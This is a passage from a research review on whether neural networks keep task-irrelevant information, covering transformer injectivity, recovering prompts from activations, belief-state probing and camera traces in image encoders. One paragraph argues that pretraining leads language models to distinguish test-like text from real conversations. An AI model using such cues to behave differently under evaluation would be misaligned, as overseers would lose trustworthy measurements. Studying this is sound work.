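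Braun and colleagues saw the same pattern in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units trained on MNIST digits. They added units with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, which left the outputs unchanged. The enlarged networks were no more sensitive to input noise than the originals, but their test error rose faster when the weights were noisy.

A linear network can only keep nuisances it started with, but a ReLU network can also pick them up during training. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2024) proves this for two-layer ReLU networks and data with two kinds of features: core features, which determine the label, and background features, which are independent of it. For example, a background feature might average 0.5 for both ill and healthy patients. Early in training, updates from ill patients raise a linear unit's weight on that feature, and updates from healthy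 patients lower it by the same amount, so they cancel. But a ReLU unit passes on no gradient when its output is zero. If the unit is active mainly for ill patients, their updates outweigh those from healthy patients, and the unit learns the background feature along with the core ones.

The proof allows for weight decay. The background features affect the network's output as well as its hidden layer. When they changed sign in new data, the network failed, although the core features still predicted the label perfectly. So a network can learn to use features that never helped to predict the label.

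### Transformers almost never merge two prompts

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a much more general result for decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models, in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*. In these models, the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point, and the model predicts the next token from the activation vector at the last position. They showed that different prompts almost surely produce different last-position vectors, both at initialisation and after any finite number of gradient steps.

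The proof relies on real-analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series around every point. Polynomials and exponentials are examples, and so are the usual components of a transformer, including the GELU and SiLU activation functions. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution hits with probability 0. For instance, θ² − 2 is zero at just two points, and a θ drawn from a bell curve will not land exactly on either. The argument runs as follows:

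1. Fix two prompts, and treat the squared distance between their last-position vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic. To show that it isn't zero everywhere, Nikolaou and colleagues describe one setting of the weights that separates the prompts. If the prompts first differ at some earlier token, an attention head can make the last position look almost entirely at that token.
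2. Developers draw the initial weights from a continuous distribution, so with probability 1 the weights miss the set where the two prompts collide. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so this holds for all pairs at once.
3. A gradient step is itself a real-analytic map from old weights to new ones. Almost everywhere, it can stretch or bend the space of weights but cannot flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. The weights therefore still have a continuous distribution after each step, and still miss the collisions.

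Somebody could build a collision by hand, for example by giving two words the same embedding vector. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. It covers plain gradient descent with full or partial batches, but developers mostly train large models with variants of an optimiser called Adam.

Nikolaou and colleagues therefore searched for collisions in real models. They ran 100,000 passages of web text, encyclopedia articles and code through six models and compared about 5 billion pairs of the resulting vectors. They found no collisions, which they defined as two vectors less than 0.000001 apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest vectors were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. For two models, they also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared 343 billion pairs, again without finding a collision.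 *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no collisions in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models, even with activations rounded to 8 bits.

In another test, Nikolaou and colleagues added the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox and a lazy dog to the end of 10,000 random Wikipedia passages. The predicted next word was "dog" every time, but the two closest last-layer vectors were still 6.2 apart in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.5 apart in Mistral-7B. The information kept in these vectors may still affect the prediction, because prompts with the same most likely next word can give different probabilities to other words.

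If no two prompts share a vector, then the vector Z carries as much information as the prompt X about any condition C, so I(Z;C) = I(X;C). This applies equally to whether the prompt comes from a test and whether it has an odd number of tokens. It also applies to an untrained model with random weights. The theorem therefore can't explain why a simple probe reads one property easily and fails on another, or identify which properties the model uses.

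### Recovering prompts from activations

Nikolaou and colleagues also turned the theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT, which recovers a prompt from one layer's activations at every position. It works from left to right, adding a candidate token to those already recovered, running the model, and checking whether the resulting vector matches the recorded one. At worst it must try the whole vocabulary at each position, but a gradient-guided search needed only about 0.2% of it in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On 100 GPT-2 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

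This success is weaker evidence of retention than it may seem, because SIPIT recovers each token from the vector at that token's own position, where that token is the input. The theorem implies that the last vector alone determines the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovering the prompt efficiently from that vector to future work.

Some tokens are also harder to recover than others. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) inverted GPT-2's last layer by optimising a continuous stand-in for each token and choosing a real token only at the end. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with 10,000 candidates and more optimisation steps. The tokens they failed to recover were mostly common function words, whose embeddings lie close to those of many other tokens.

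In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) tested whether the differences between prompts in a model's activations survive noise. An inversion program recovered 94% of GPT-2 prompts from clean activations, but none after Bell added noise that was largest in the coordinates with the least effect on the prediction. However, noise that erases these differences tends to damage the predictions too. None of the 1,536 noise settings Bell tried both kept the predictions reasonably intact and hid the prompts reasonably well from an attacker who knew how the noise was distributed.

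Bell also compared the directions in which prompts differ with the directions to which the prediction is sensitive. On a scale where 1 means the two coincide, five models scored between 0.33 and 0.77. The overlap is substantial but partial, so prompts can differ in ways that hardly affect the next-token prediction but that an attacker can exploit.

This is consistent with the compression that Conklin and colleagues measured in OLMo2. Their measure, like the binned estimates for smaller networks, depends on how closely the vectors cluster, not on whether they are distinct. Suppose two prompts have vectors 1.3 apart. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to every activation, the best possible classifier separates them with an AUROC of 1.0. With a standard deviation of 5, the AUROC is only 0.57, although the vectors themselves are still 1.3 apart.

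Distance and other measures of compression can even move in opposite directions. In GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues compared 1,000 one-token continuations of each of 100 prompts. Between the first layer and the last, the average smallest distance between continuations rose from 1.9 to 4.6, while the estimated number of dimensions they occupied fell from 21 to 16. (Part of the increase in distance may simply reflect that activation vectors in a transformer tend to get longer with depth.)

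### Classifiers that recover the factors behind the data

Injectivity doesn't make information easy to read, but another theorem is about information that a linear probe can read. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved that under certain assumptions, a trained classifier's last hidden representation is a linear transformation of the latent factors that produced the data. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classifiers, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The main assumptions are these:

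- Each input comes from a latent vector z, a point on a sphere in d dimensions, through a process that never turns two latent vectors into the same input.
- Each class c has its own vector v_c on the sphere, and members of the class scatter evenly around it, with a density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). The larger κ is, the tighter the class.
- The differences between class vectors span all d dimensions.
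- Training reaches the global minimum of the loss.

The reasoning is short. At the minimum, the network's probabilities equal the true ones. If the classes are equally common, the true log-odds between classes c and k are κ(v_c − v_k)·z. The network computes its log-odds from its last hidden representation f(x) as β(w_c − w_k)·f(x), where the w's are its output weights and β is a scaling factor. The two must be equal for every pair of classes:

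β(w_c − w_k)·f(x) = κ(v_c − v_k)·z.

The differences v_c − v_k span all d dimensions, so these equations determine z as a linear function of f(x), and a linear probe can recover every latent factor.

Suppose one coordinate of z describes the scanner, and the hospital assigns scanners regardless of diagnosis. Every class vector then has the same scanner coordinate. If v_ill = (0.8, 0.6) and v_healthy = (−0.8, 0.6), for example, their difference is (1.6, 0), so the scanner coordinate cancels. The network can keep or discard the scanner information at the same loss, and the theorem does not apply. The number of classes also limits what can be recovered. K class vectors have at most K − 1 independent differences, so a choice between ill and healthy can guarantee the recovery of only one dimension.

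The theorem fits shortcuts better. If one scanner handles more of the ill patients, the class vectors differ in the scanner coordinate and the theorem's conclusion may hold. The fit is still rough because the theorem assumes variables that vary continuously over a sphere, and the scanner variable is binary.

It is also debatable whether the factors in this theorem count as information the task doesn't need. If one patient has a 70% probability of being ill and another has a 95% probability, the more likely diagnosis is the same for both, but the network needs to distinguish them to minimise cross-entropy. In simulations with 100 classes and five latent dimensions, a linear map from the representation explained 99.8% of the variance in the latent factors when κ was 10, but 65.5% when κ was 50. A likely reason is that the tighter classes at κ = 50 hardly overlap, so nearly all the probabilities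 are close to 0 or 1 and a member's position within its class has little effect on the loss.

In image experiments, Reizinger and colleagues found more information than the theorem guarantees. One collection, Shapes 3D, contains every combination of an object's shape, size and viewing angle, so size and angle are independent of shape. They trained a convolutional network to name the shape, then tried to predict the other factors with a linear probe. For size, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.21 from the raw pixels and 0.99 from the network's representation. For angle, it was 0.04 and 0.93. The class vectors would be identical in both factors, so the theorem can't account for this. They did not test an untrained network for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training.

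In two networks trained on ImageNet photographs, linear probes could predict most of the factors that human annotators had labelled, usually well above chance. But for "darker" and "brighter", the labels most like a camera's exposure setting, probes also succeeded on untrained networks or on the pixels themselves.

### Why predicting text requires information about its source

Information about a text's source helps a language model predict what comes next, so it is not surplus to the pretraining task. Suppose half the documents in a corpus come from source A, where each token is a 1 with probability 0.9, and half from source B, where the probability is 0.1. The first token is equally likely to be a 0 or a 1, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If it is a 1, the document comes from A with probability 0.9. The next token is then a 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the uncertainty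 drops to 0.68 bits. With more tokens, the uncertainty approaches 0.47 bits per token, whereas a model that did not track the source would stay at 1 bit.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that any model that minimises its next-token prediction loss on a mixture of sources has to adapt its predictions as the context reveals which source produced it. In their experiments with small transformers and artificial sources, the loss at each position converged during training to the value they had calculated in advance.

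By Riechers and colleagues' definition, two histories belong to the same predictive state if they give the same probabilities to every possible continuation. An ideal predictor can forget the differences between such histories without predicting any worse. It isn't enough for two histories to agree on the next token, since they may still diverge later. Representing whether a text comes from a test therefore improves a pretrained model's predictions only if tests and other texts continue differently.

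A belief state is the set of probabilities an ideal reader would assign to the source's hidden states, given the text so far. More generally, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines it as a sufficient statistic of the past for predicting all future tokens. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states inside small transformers. Their training sequences came from hidden Markov models, which move at random between a few hidden states and emit a token at each move. Because they knew the transition probabilities, they could compute the correct belief state for every sequence. They then fit a linear map to these belief states from the residual stream, the running vector to which each transformer layer adds its output.

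For a process with three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle, and the linear map recovered this pattern from the last layer. The pattern still appeared on held-out data when Shai and colleagues fitted the map to only 20% of the inputs, but it disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among inputs.

A second process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the third depends on both. Many of this process's 36 belief states therefore give the same next-token probabilities but different probabilities for later tokens. The transformer still represented these states differently. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between next-token probabilities much less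 well (R² = 0.31).

No single layer contained the full set of beliefs for this process, but all the layers together did. The last layer can lose differences that don't affect the next token, so if a language model tracks a condition that matters only for later text, a probe on that layer may miss it.

The theory is less conclusive for transformers than for recurrent networks, which must store all their information about the past in one state. A transformer can instead retrieve information from earlier positions. The theory also doesn't require a transformer to encode its belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues found a linear encoding in trained networks, but they mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit task without one.

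Later work has tested whether transformers use these beliefs. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) extends the theory to sequences produced by several hidden processes at once. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies two processes that influence each other, and reports that linear probes recover the model's beliefs about them with an R² of at least 0.996. Replacing the activations for either process closed 97% to 99% of the distance to the intended result.

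*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) finds similar structure in pretrained language models prompted with hidden Markov sequences. The beliefs were linearly decodable, and changing them altered the next-token prediction. But next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, so the intervention may have worked only through the part of the belief that determines those probabilities. It is still unknown whether the rest of the belief affects later tokens.

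Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tested a case much closer to condition information. Jerpelea used Google's Gemma-2-2B to generate 400,000 short documents, steering it along one of eight unrelated directions in its activations. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the steering switched to a neighbouring direction about once every 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the text alone, with no labels for the directions.

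A linear probe on the new model identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for uniform guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to Gemma's probabilities. Each token provided about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This adds up to 1 or 2 nats over 20 tokens, while identifying one of eight equally likely directions takes about 2.1 nats. The model had learned to accumulate weak evidence about how the text was produced, although it was trained only to predict the text.

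Part of this ability came from learning to recognise the eight styles. A control model, whose training text switched at random to any of the other seven directions, reached 52% on the same documents. The remaining difference suggests that the main model had also learned which direction tends to follow which.

Shai and colleagues note that the belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model has to compress it. The theory for ideal predictors doesn't determine what information is lost, but a model is less likely to keep information about a condition that rarely affects the text than about one that affects every sentence.

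Web text includes exam papers, benchmark files and records of conversations. These continue in different ways, so pretraining rewards a model for telling them apart. The categories do not necessarily match the difference between an AI test and real use, since a realistic simulated conversation may resemble a real one more than it resembles an exam. Post-training may later reward the same reply in both settings, but, as in the two-layer network, the loss alone does not push the model to remove the distinction.

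## Experiments that set how relevant a feature is

In ordinary data, nobody knows exactly how much the camera or scanner reveals about the right answer. Several groups have therefore built datasets in which they control this, trained networks on them, and probed the networks for features that predict the answer well, weakly or not at all. Their conclusions depend partly on whether they compare a probe's accuracy with chance or with its accuracy on the same network before training. For an irrelevant feature, the accuracy after training can be far above chance and still lower than it was before training.

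### What training does to irrelevant features

In *What shapes feature representations*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 image networks on two synthetic datasets. In one, each picture showed a large letter (the shape) built from small copies of another letter (the texture). In the other, each picture showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Each network learned to name one feature while the others varied independently of it. Hermann and Lampinen then trained linear probes on the upper layers.

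Much of the information was there before training. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified both the large and the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. They identified colour perfectly in the second collection, shape less well and texture worst. The next layers, which are fully connected, carried less information about all of these features.

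Probes read the target feature more accurately in the trained networks than in the untrained network, and the irrelevant features less accurately. Accuracy on the irrelevant features again fell from layer to layer but was still better than chance, so the networks had lost only some of that information.

Hermann and Lampinen did not isolate the cause of the loss. One possible cause is weight decay, which they used in training. Another is that they narrowed AlexNet's fully connected layers, to 29 units each in the second collection, which left less room for features the network doesn't use.

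### Easy and hard features

To vary how difficult a feature is to extract, Hermann and Lampinen switched to 32-bit strings and a plain five-layer network. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first 16 bits. The hard feature was the XOR of two of the other 16 bits. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time in every dataset. How often the easy feature matched the label ranged across datasets from 50%, where it is irrelevant, to 100%.

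When the easy feature was irrelevant, probes on the last hidden layer could still decode it fairly accurately, but they could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. Nonlinear probes trained on more data recovered the unused hard feature little better than linear ones did. Once the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard feature, even though the hard feature predicted the label more accurately.

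Probes recovered individual input bits better than their combination, reading a single bit correctly about 80% of the time even if it belonged to an irrelevant feature. If a probe reads each of two bits correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, their XOR is right when both readings are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A modest loss of detail can therefore do much more damage to a feature that depends on several details.

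How much of a feature a probe can read also depends on how long the network has trained. Hermann and Lampinen tracked a case where the easy feature matched the label 65% of the time. Before training, a probe could read the easy feature with about 75% accuracy. That accuracy rose sharply early in training, then fell as the network learned the hard feature, but stayed above chance. A probe run early in training would therefore have suggested much stronger retention than one run at the end.

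A scanner's printed mark resembles the easy feature, while a condition that shows only in how several parts of an input fit together resembles the hard one. These results suggest that a network is unlikely to keep the second kind of condition in readable form unless it helps with the task.

### Strong representation is not importance

How easy a feature is to learn also affects how strongly a network represents it when the task requires it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output several independent features at once, so that all of them mattered equally. In the simplest case, the easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the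 variance in the last hidden layer.

If the easy feature moves the activations by 3 units in either direction along one axis, and the hard feature moves them by 1 unit along another, the easy feature accounts for 9/10 of the variance and the hard one for 1/10, although a linear probe decodes both without error. Flipping the easy feature takes a shift of 6 units, while flipping the hard one takes 2. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed this pattern by intervening on a trained network, where smaller shifts flipped the answer about the hard feature. Neither intervention changed the answer about the other feature unless the shift was extremely large.

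Part of the bias came from the order of learning, since the gap narrowed but did not close when the networks learned the hard feature first. Features present in 10% of the examples also took up less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. The bias toward easy features is not universal. Networks trained to convergence with dropout and the Adam optimiser could slightly favour the hard feature, and ResNets trained to name colour, texture and shape favoured shape, although colour was the easiest to learn.

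This creates a problem for summarising a representation by its main directions of variation. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components of one network, its outputs for the easy feature were still perfectly accurate, but its outputs for the hard feature were no better than chance until they kept at least four. A faint camera trace could likewise affect an output much more than a prominent one.

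### Holding a property constant

Researchers can make a linguistic property useless for a task by selecting training examples in which it never changes. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) did this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From about 393,000 training pairs, they selected the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help to distinguish between the pairs. They made similar selections for singular subjects and singular objects, and compared networks trained on each selection with networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

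The table gives probe accuracies for one of their sentence encoders, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions and averages its hidden states. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. "Pretrained" means the network started with word vectors already trained on a large body of text, and "random" means it started with random ones.

| Property probed | Pretrained, ordinary pairs | Pretrained, property constant | Random, ordinary pairs | Random, property constant |
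|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Making the property useless for the task barely changed the probes' accuracy, while replacing the pretrained word vectors lowered it by 10 to 20 points. The earlier training therefore accounted for a considerable part of the probes' margin over guessing, more than half for tense and between a third and a half for the other two properties. In any model built on top of a pretrained one, a probe cannot distinguish information learned from the latest task from information the model already contained.

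The design is limited as a test of whether networks discard nuisances. A network trained only on past-tense sentences never has to give the same answer across tenses, so it has little opportunity to become invariant to tense. The results are better evidence about a condition that was constant in training, such as a single hospital's scanner, than about one that varied.

Ravichander and colleagues also tested an irrelevant property that did vary. They trained networks to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b, and inserted the letter c at a random later position in half the strings. Probes detected the c well above chance. As the researchers reduced the encoder from 600 hidden units to 10, the probes did worse while accuracy on the task stayed about the same. This suggests that spare capacity helps networks keep irrelevant information. The probes were compared with chance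 rather than with probes on an untrained encoder, so the results don't show whether training had removed some of that information.

### Networks that copy their inputs

In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel asked the stricter question of whether networks keep only what an ideal solution needs. Their networks received input from two groups of 50 simulated neurons, and each neuron fired most when the quantity it responded to was near its preferred value. In the simpler task, cue combination, both groups responded to the same quantity, which the network had to estimate. In the other task, the groups responded to different quantities, and the network had to estimate their sum.

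A factor called the gain multiplied all the firing rates in a group and varied from trial to trial, much as contrast does in vision. It was independent of the answer, but the network needed it to judge how reliable each group was. The best estimate in cue combination weights each group roughly in proportion to its gain, so gains of 0.25 and 1.25 call for weights of 1/6 and 5/6. The gain is therefore a key to interpreting the firing rates, just as a writer's nationality is a key to whether 03/04 means March 4 or April 3.

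An ideal observer would compute a posterior, the probability of each possible value given the neurons' activity. Kalburge and Lengyel trained one probe to recover the posterior from the hidden layer and another to reconstruct the original activity of all 100 neurons. They compared the results with those from two reference networks, a "copycat" that passed its input straight to the hidden layer and a hand-built network that encoded only the posterior.

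The trained networks encoded the posterior well, but they compressed their inputs no more than the copycat did. *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025), a shorter report of this work, adds that small starting weights led to some compression early in training on the sum task, but this compression soon disappeared as the posterior became easier to decode.

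This setup put little pressure on the networks to discard information, because they had only one hidden layer, with 200 units for 100 inputs. The input neurons were noisy, but Braun and colleagues showed that in linear networks, input noise alone does not favour dropping irrelevant directions.

Training on a narrow range of gains led to compression in some cases, but the compression removed useful information. Networks trained only on gains of 0.25 and 0.5 encoded the posterior well at first, then gradually lost information about the input and ended up behaving as though every trial were equally uncertain.

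Kalburge and Lengyel also trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to track a changing quantity through noisy measurements. When the noise level is known, the optimal method is the Kalman filter, which keeps only a running estimate and its uncertainty. The networks had 13 hidden units for sequences of 40 measurements, so they could not store everything. They discarded more about old measurements than about recent ones, but far less than an optimal filter would, and they compressed less as training went on. Even networks with 5 hidden units showed the same pattern, so limited capacity evidently doesn't guarantee that a network keeps the right summary.

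*Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) describes recurrent networks that were trained on nine memory tasks with pictures of objects and represented both relevant and irrelevant properties during each task. The networks may have kept a property that was irrelevant to one task because another task needed it, so this is weaker evidence that networks keep information no task has ever needed.

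### How a classification loss can remove information

Kalburge and Lengyel's networks learned to minimise squared error, which stops changing the weights once the outputs are right. Cross-entropy keeps changing them because it never quite reaches zero, as a classifier can always become more confident. Late in training, this tends to gather the last-layer activations for each class around a single point, a phenomenon called neural collapse, and to move the points for different classes apart.

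Kopp, Pernkopf and Geiger (2026), in *Compression Through Time*, studied this effect in LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. They restricted the hidden units' outputs to −1 or 1, which made the number of possible patterns finite and let them estimate I(X;Z) without the binning problems of earlier studies. When they optimised the activations directly, as if the earlier layers could compute anything, each class collapsed into one pattern. When they added a penalty for separating points that had started close together, more patterns remained, without necessarily reducing accuracy.

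They then trained LSTMs to sort artificial sequences of 150 steps into two classes. Without a signal for the end of the sequence, the hidden pattern contained about 3.5 bits about the input at both step 140 and step 150. When an extra input marked the last ten steps, it contained 5.3 bits at step 140 and 2.5 at step 150.

Kopp and colleagues explain this by the hidden pattern's use as both memory and the basis for the final answer. An LSTM applies the same weights at every step, so pressure to compress at the end spreads to earlier steps unless something distinguishes them. The end signal lets the network keep more in memory until it has to answer, and compress then. Even then, the label accounts for at most 1 of the remaining 2.5 bits, so at least 1.5 bits describe something else about the sequence.

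Small changes to the loss can alter this pressure. Label smoothing, a common training technique, lowers the correct class's target slightly below 100% and spreads the difference evenly over the other classes. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the targets are 91% for the correct class and 1% for each of the others. Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, found that label smoothing makes networks less sensitive to input variation that is irrelevant to the task. But Kudo's theory treats the network's output as the representation, so it doesn't guarantee that the hidden layers lose the same information.

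### When irrelevant features become shortcuts

Hermann and Lampinen also varied how well a second feature in their pictures predicted the label. When colour and shape both predicted it perfectly, the networks favoured colour. When shape and texture both did, the networks favoured shape. The other feature was sometimes harder to read from the trained network than from an untrained one, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

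In another set of experiments, one feature determined the label and a second feature was correlated with the first to varying degrees. Training generally suppressed the second feature or left it unchanged, and the amount of suppression hardly depended on the correlation. The second feature became slightly easier to read than before training only when the two features matched about 90% of the time.

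Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found that correlation had a much stronger effect with JPEG compression. JPEG files discard fine detail according to a quality setting, and many also store colour at a lower resolution than brightness. The researchers combined 11 quality levels with 2 ways of storing colour to get 22 settings, and randomly assigned one to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise.

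If the classes and settings are equally common, identifying the class takes about 10 bits. The JPEG setting supplies 0 of those bits when p is 0%, 0.3 at 20%, 1.4 at 50%, and 4.5 at 100%. At 100%, knowing the setting narrows 1,000 classes down to about 45.

Stojnić and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each version and fitted linear probes to its final representation. At zero correlation, the probes identified JPEG settings with close to chance accuracy, which was lower than for a network trained on the original ImageNet. Their accuracy increased with p. The probes also became better at identifying the amount of resizing, the camera's manufacturer and the lens aperture, although the experimenters had tied none of these to the classes. The network seems to have learned to preserve fine pixel-level traces in general.

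The model also used the JPEG settings to classify images. When the settings were strongly correlated with the classes in training, accuracy fell on the ordinary test images but rose on test images whose settings followed the training pattern. Stojnić and colleagues found similar results for two vision transformers, and for a ResNet-50 when they tied image resizing to the classes instead.

They also measured how much processing distracts a nearest-neighbour classifier, using a test from an audit of pretrained image models by Ramos and colleagues. This classifier labels an image by finding the stored images with the most similar representations. In one run, the stored images of the correct class have the same JPEG setting as the test image and all others have a different one. The other run reverses this. The distraction score is the difference in accuracy between the two runs, and it also increased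 with p. Because the score depends on distances between representations, it is sensitive to how strongly the network represents JPEG settings as well as to whether it represents them at all.

### Camera settings and image captions

Natural correlations are much weaker than most of these artificial ones. Stojnić and colleagues measured the association between JPEG settings and classes with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible association). It was 0.047 in the standard ImageNet collection and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger version encoded more processing and camera information, and this information interfered more with their performance. But the collections differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that the stronger correlation caused these effects.

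A more controlled test used LAION, a collection of web images with captions, about 40 million of which came with camera records. Stojnić and colleagues grouped the captions into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They selected three subsets of 6.4 million images each, in which the association between topic and camera settings was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. They trained networks on these subsets to match images with their captions.

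The networks trained on the strongest association had the highest distraction scores and were the worst at recognising ordinary image content. Those trained on the weakest association tended to have the lowest distraction scores and the best recognition. Stojnić and colleagues regard distraction as the more important signal, but the linear probes gave less conclusive results. The LAION experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the JPEG one for the narrower claim that correlation makes a network retain camera information. Correlation may have changed how strongly the networks represented camera settings without much changing whether a probe could read them.

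### Making the traces matter less

Stojnić and colleagues also tried to reduce the traces in networks trained on the original ImageNet. In one approach, they added random colour changes, blurring and greyscale conversion during training. Blurring alone noticeably reduced sensitivity to processing but had little effect on camera traces, while the combination reduced both.

Their other approach adds one linear layer to a trained network. They alternate between training a classifier to identify JPEG settings from the layer's output and adjusting the layer to make that classifier as uncertain as possible. The adjustment also pushes apart the representations of images that share a setting and keeps each representation close to the original. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50. Its last row gives the accuracy of random guessing among equally common categories.

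| Treatment | JPEG probe | Resizing probe | Camera-maker probe | JPEG distraction score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 63.4% | 23.8% | 2.7 | 78.2% |
| Extra augmentation | 30.7% | 53.1% | 21.4% | 1.4 | 77.3% |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 56.1% | 19.4% | 0.8 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 46.9% | 18.9% | 0.3 | 76.5% |
| Guessing | 16.7% | 33.3% | 11.1% | – | – |

The added layer was trained only against JPEG settings, but it also made resizing and the camera maker harder to identify. Together, the two treatments cut the JPEG distraction score by almost 90%, but a probe could still identify JPEG settings better than chance. So a network's representations can retain information that has very little effect on which images are close together.

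A linear layer with as many outputs as inputs can remove information only if it maps some directions to zero. Otherwise a probe could undo it by applying the inverse. The drop in accuracy could also mean that the layer shrank the relevant directions so much that a newly trained probe did not detect them.

The same layer reduced sensitivity in several widely used pretrained models, including CLIP and DINOv2, with little or no loss in recognition performance. Reducing the traces can also help models recognize unfamiliar images. The extra augmentation raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on a test of artistic renditions and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches.

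### Why the results differ

Correlation had little effect in Hermann and Lampinen's pictures and a large one in the JPEG experiment, probably because the shortcut helped the second network more. In the pictures, the target feature determined the label, so a network that had learned it gained nothing from a correlated colour or texture. ImageNet classes are much harder to recognise, so a JPEG setting that rules out most of them is useful. The setting is also available early in the network, since probes could already read it accurately after the second of ResNet-50's five blocks.

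Up to the third block, probe accuracy rose similarly in networks trained with and without the artificial correlation. After that, it fell in the network trained on the original ImageNet but kept rising in the one trained with a strong correlation. A researcher who probed only the third block could therefore conclude that networks keep JPEG information regardless of its relevance, and would miss the large effect of relevance in the last block.

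Whether an irrelevant feature varies during training also seems to affect whether a model keeps information about it. At zero correlation, the ResNet-50 was trained on images of each class with a random mixture of JPEG settings and had to give the same answer for all of them, which works like data augmentation. Ravichander and colleagues' encoders kept information about tense, which never varied in their training data.

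One of Stojnić and colleagues' side experiments resembles the constant-tense case. They trained a network on images generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings. Probes still identified JPEG settings 29.9% of the time and resizing 61.6% of the time. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the generator had reproduced processing traces from its own training images, along with their correlations with the content. But the network may also have kept its sensitivity to JPEG settings because they never varied during training, so nothing taught it to ignore them. Probing an untrained ResNet-50 would help separate these explanations by showing how much of the 29.9% accuracy is possible without training.

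## Camera, scanner and hospital traces in pretrained image models

Most people who use image networks download a pretrained encoder, a network that turns a picture into a representation, and build their own classifier or search tool on top of it. Researchers can audit an encoder by running it on pictures whose origin they know and probing the representations for traces of that origin. These audits cover encoders that people use, but the auditors cannot control how developers trained those encoders, and developers often keep their training data private.

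### Reading the camera from a photograph

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) audited 47 encoders of three kinds. Twenty-four were caption-trained, meaning they learned to match pictures with their captions, as OpenAI's CLIP does. Eleven were label-trained and learned to name the objects in ImageNet photographs. The other twelve were self-supervised and learned, without captions or labels, to give similar representations to differently cropped and recoloured copies of the same picture.

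Ramos and colleagues recompressed each photograph with one of six JPEG settings, chosen at random, and fitted a linear probe to tell the settings apart. They did the same with three levels of sharpening, three amounts of resizing, and four interpolation methods (formulas for computing new pixels when software resizes an image). Because the settings were random, the probe could not use the subject of a picture to identify them.

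The best caption-trained encoders scored over 80% on JPEG settings, sharpening and resizing, where guessing gives 17%, 33% and 33% respectively. Interpolation was the hardest to identify, although the best encoders scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. Label-trained encoders with the ConvNeXt design also did well, and self-supervised encoders generally did worst.

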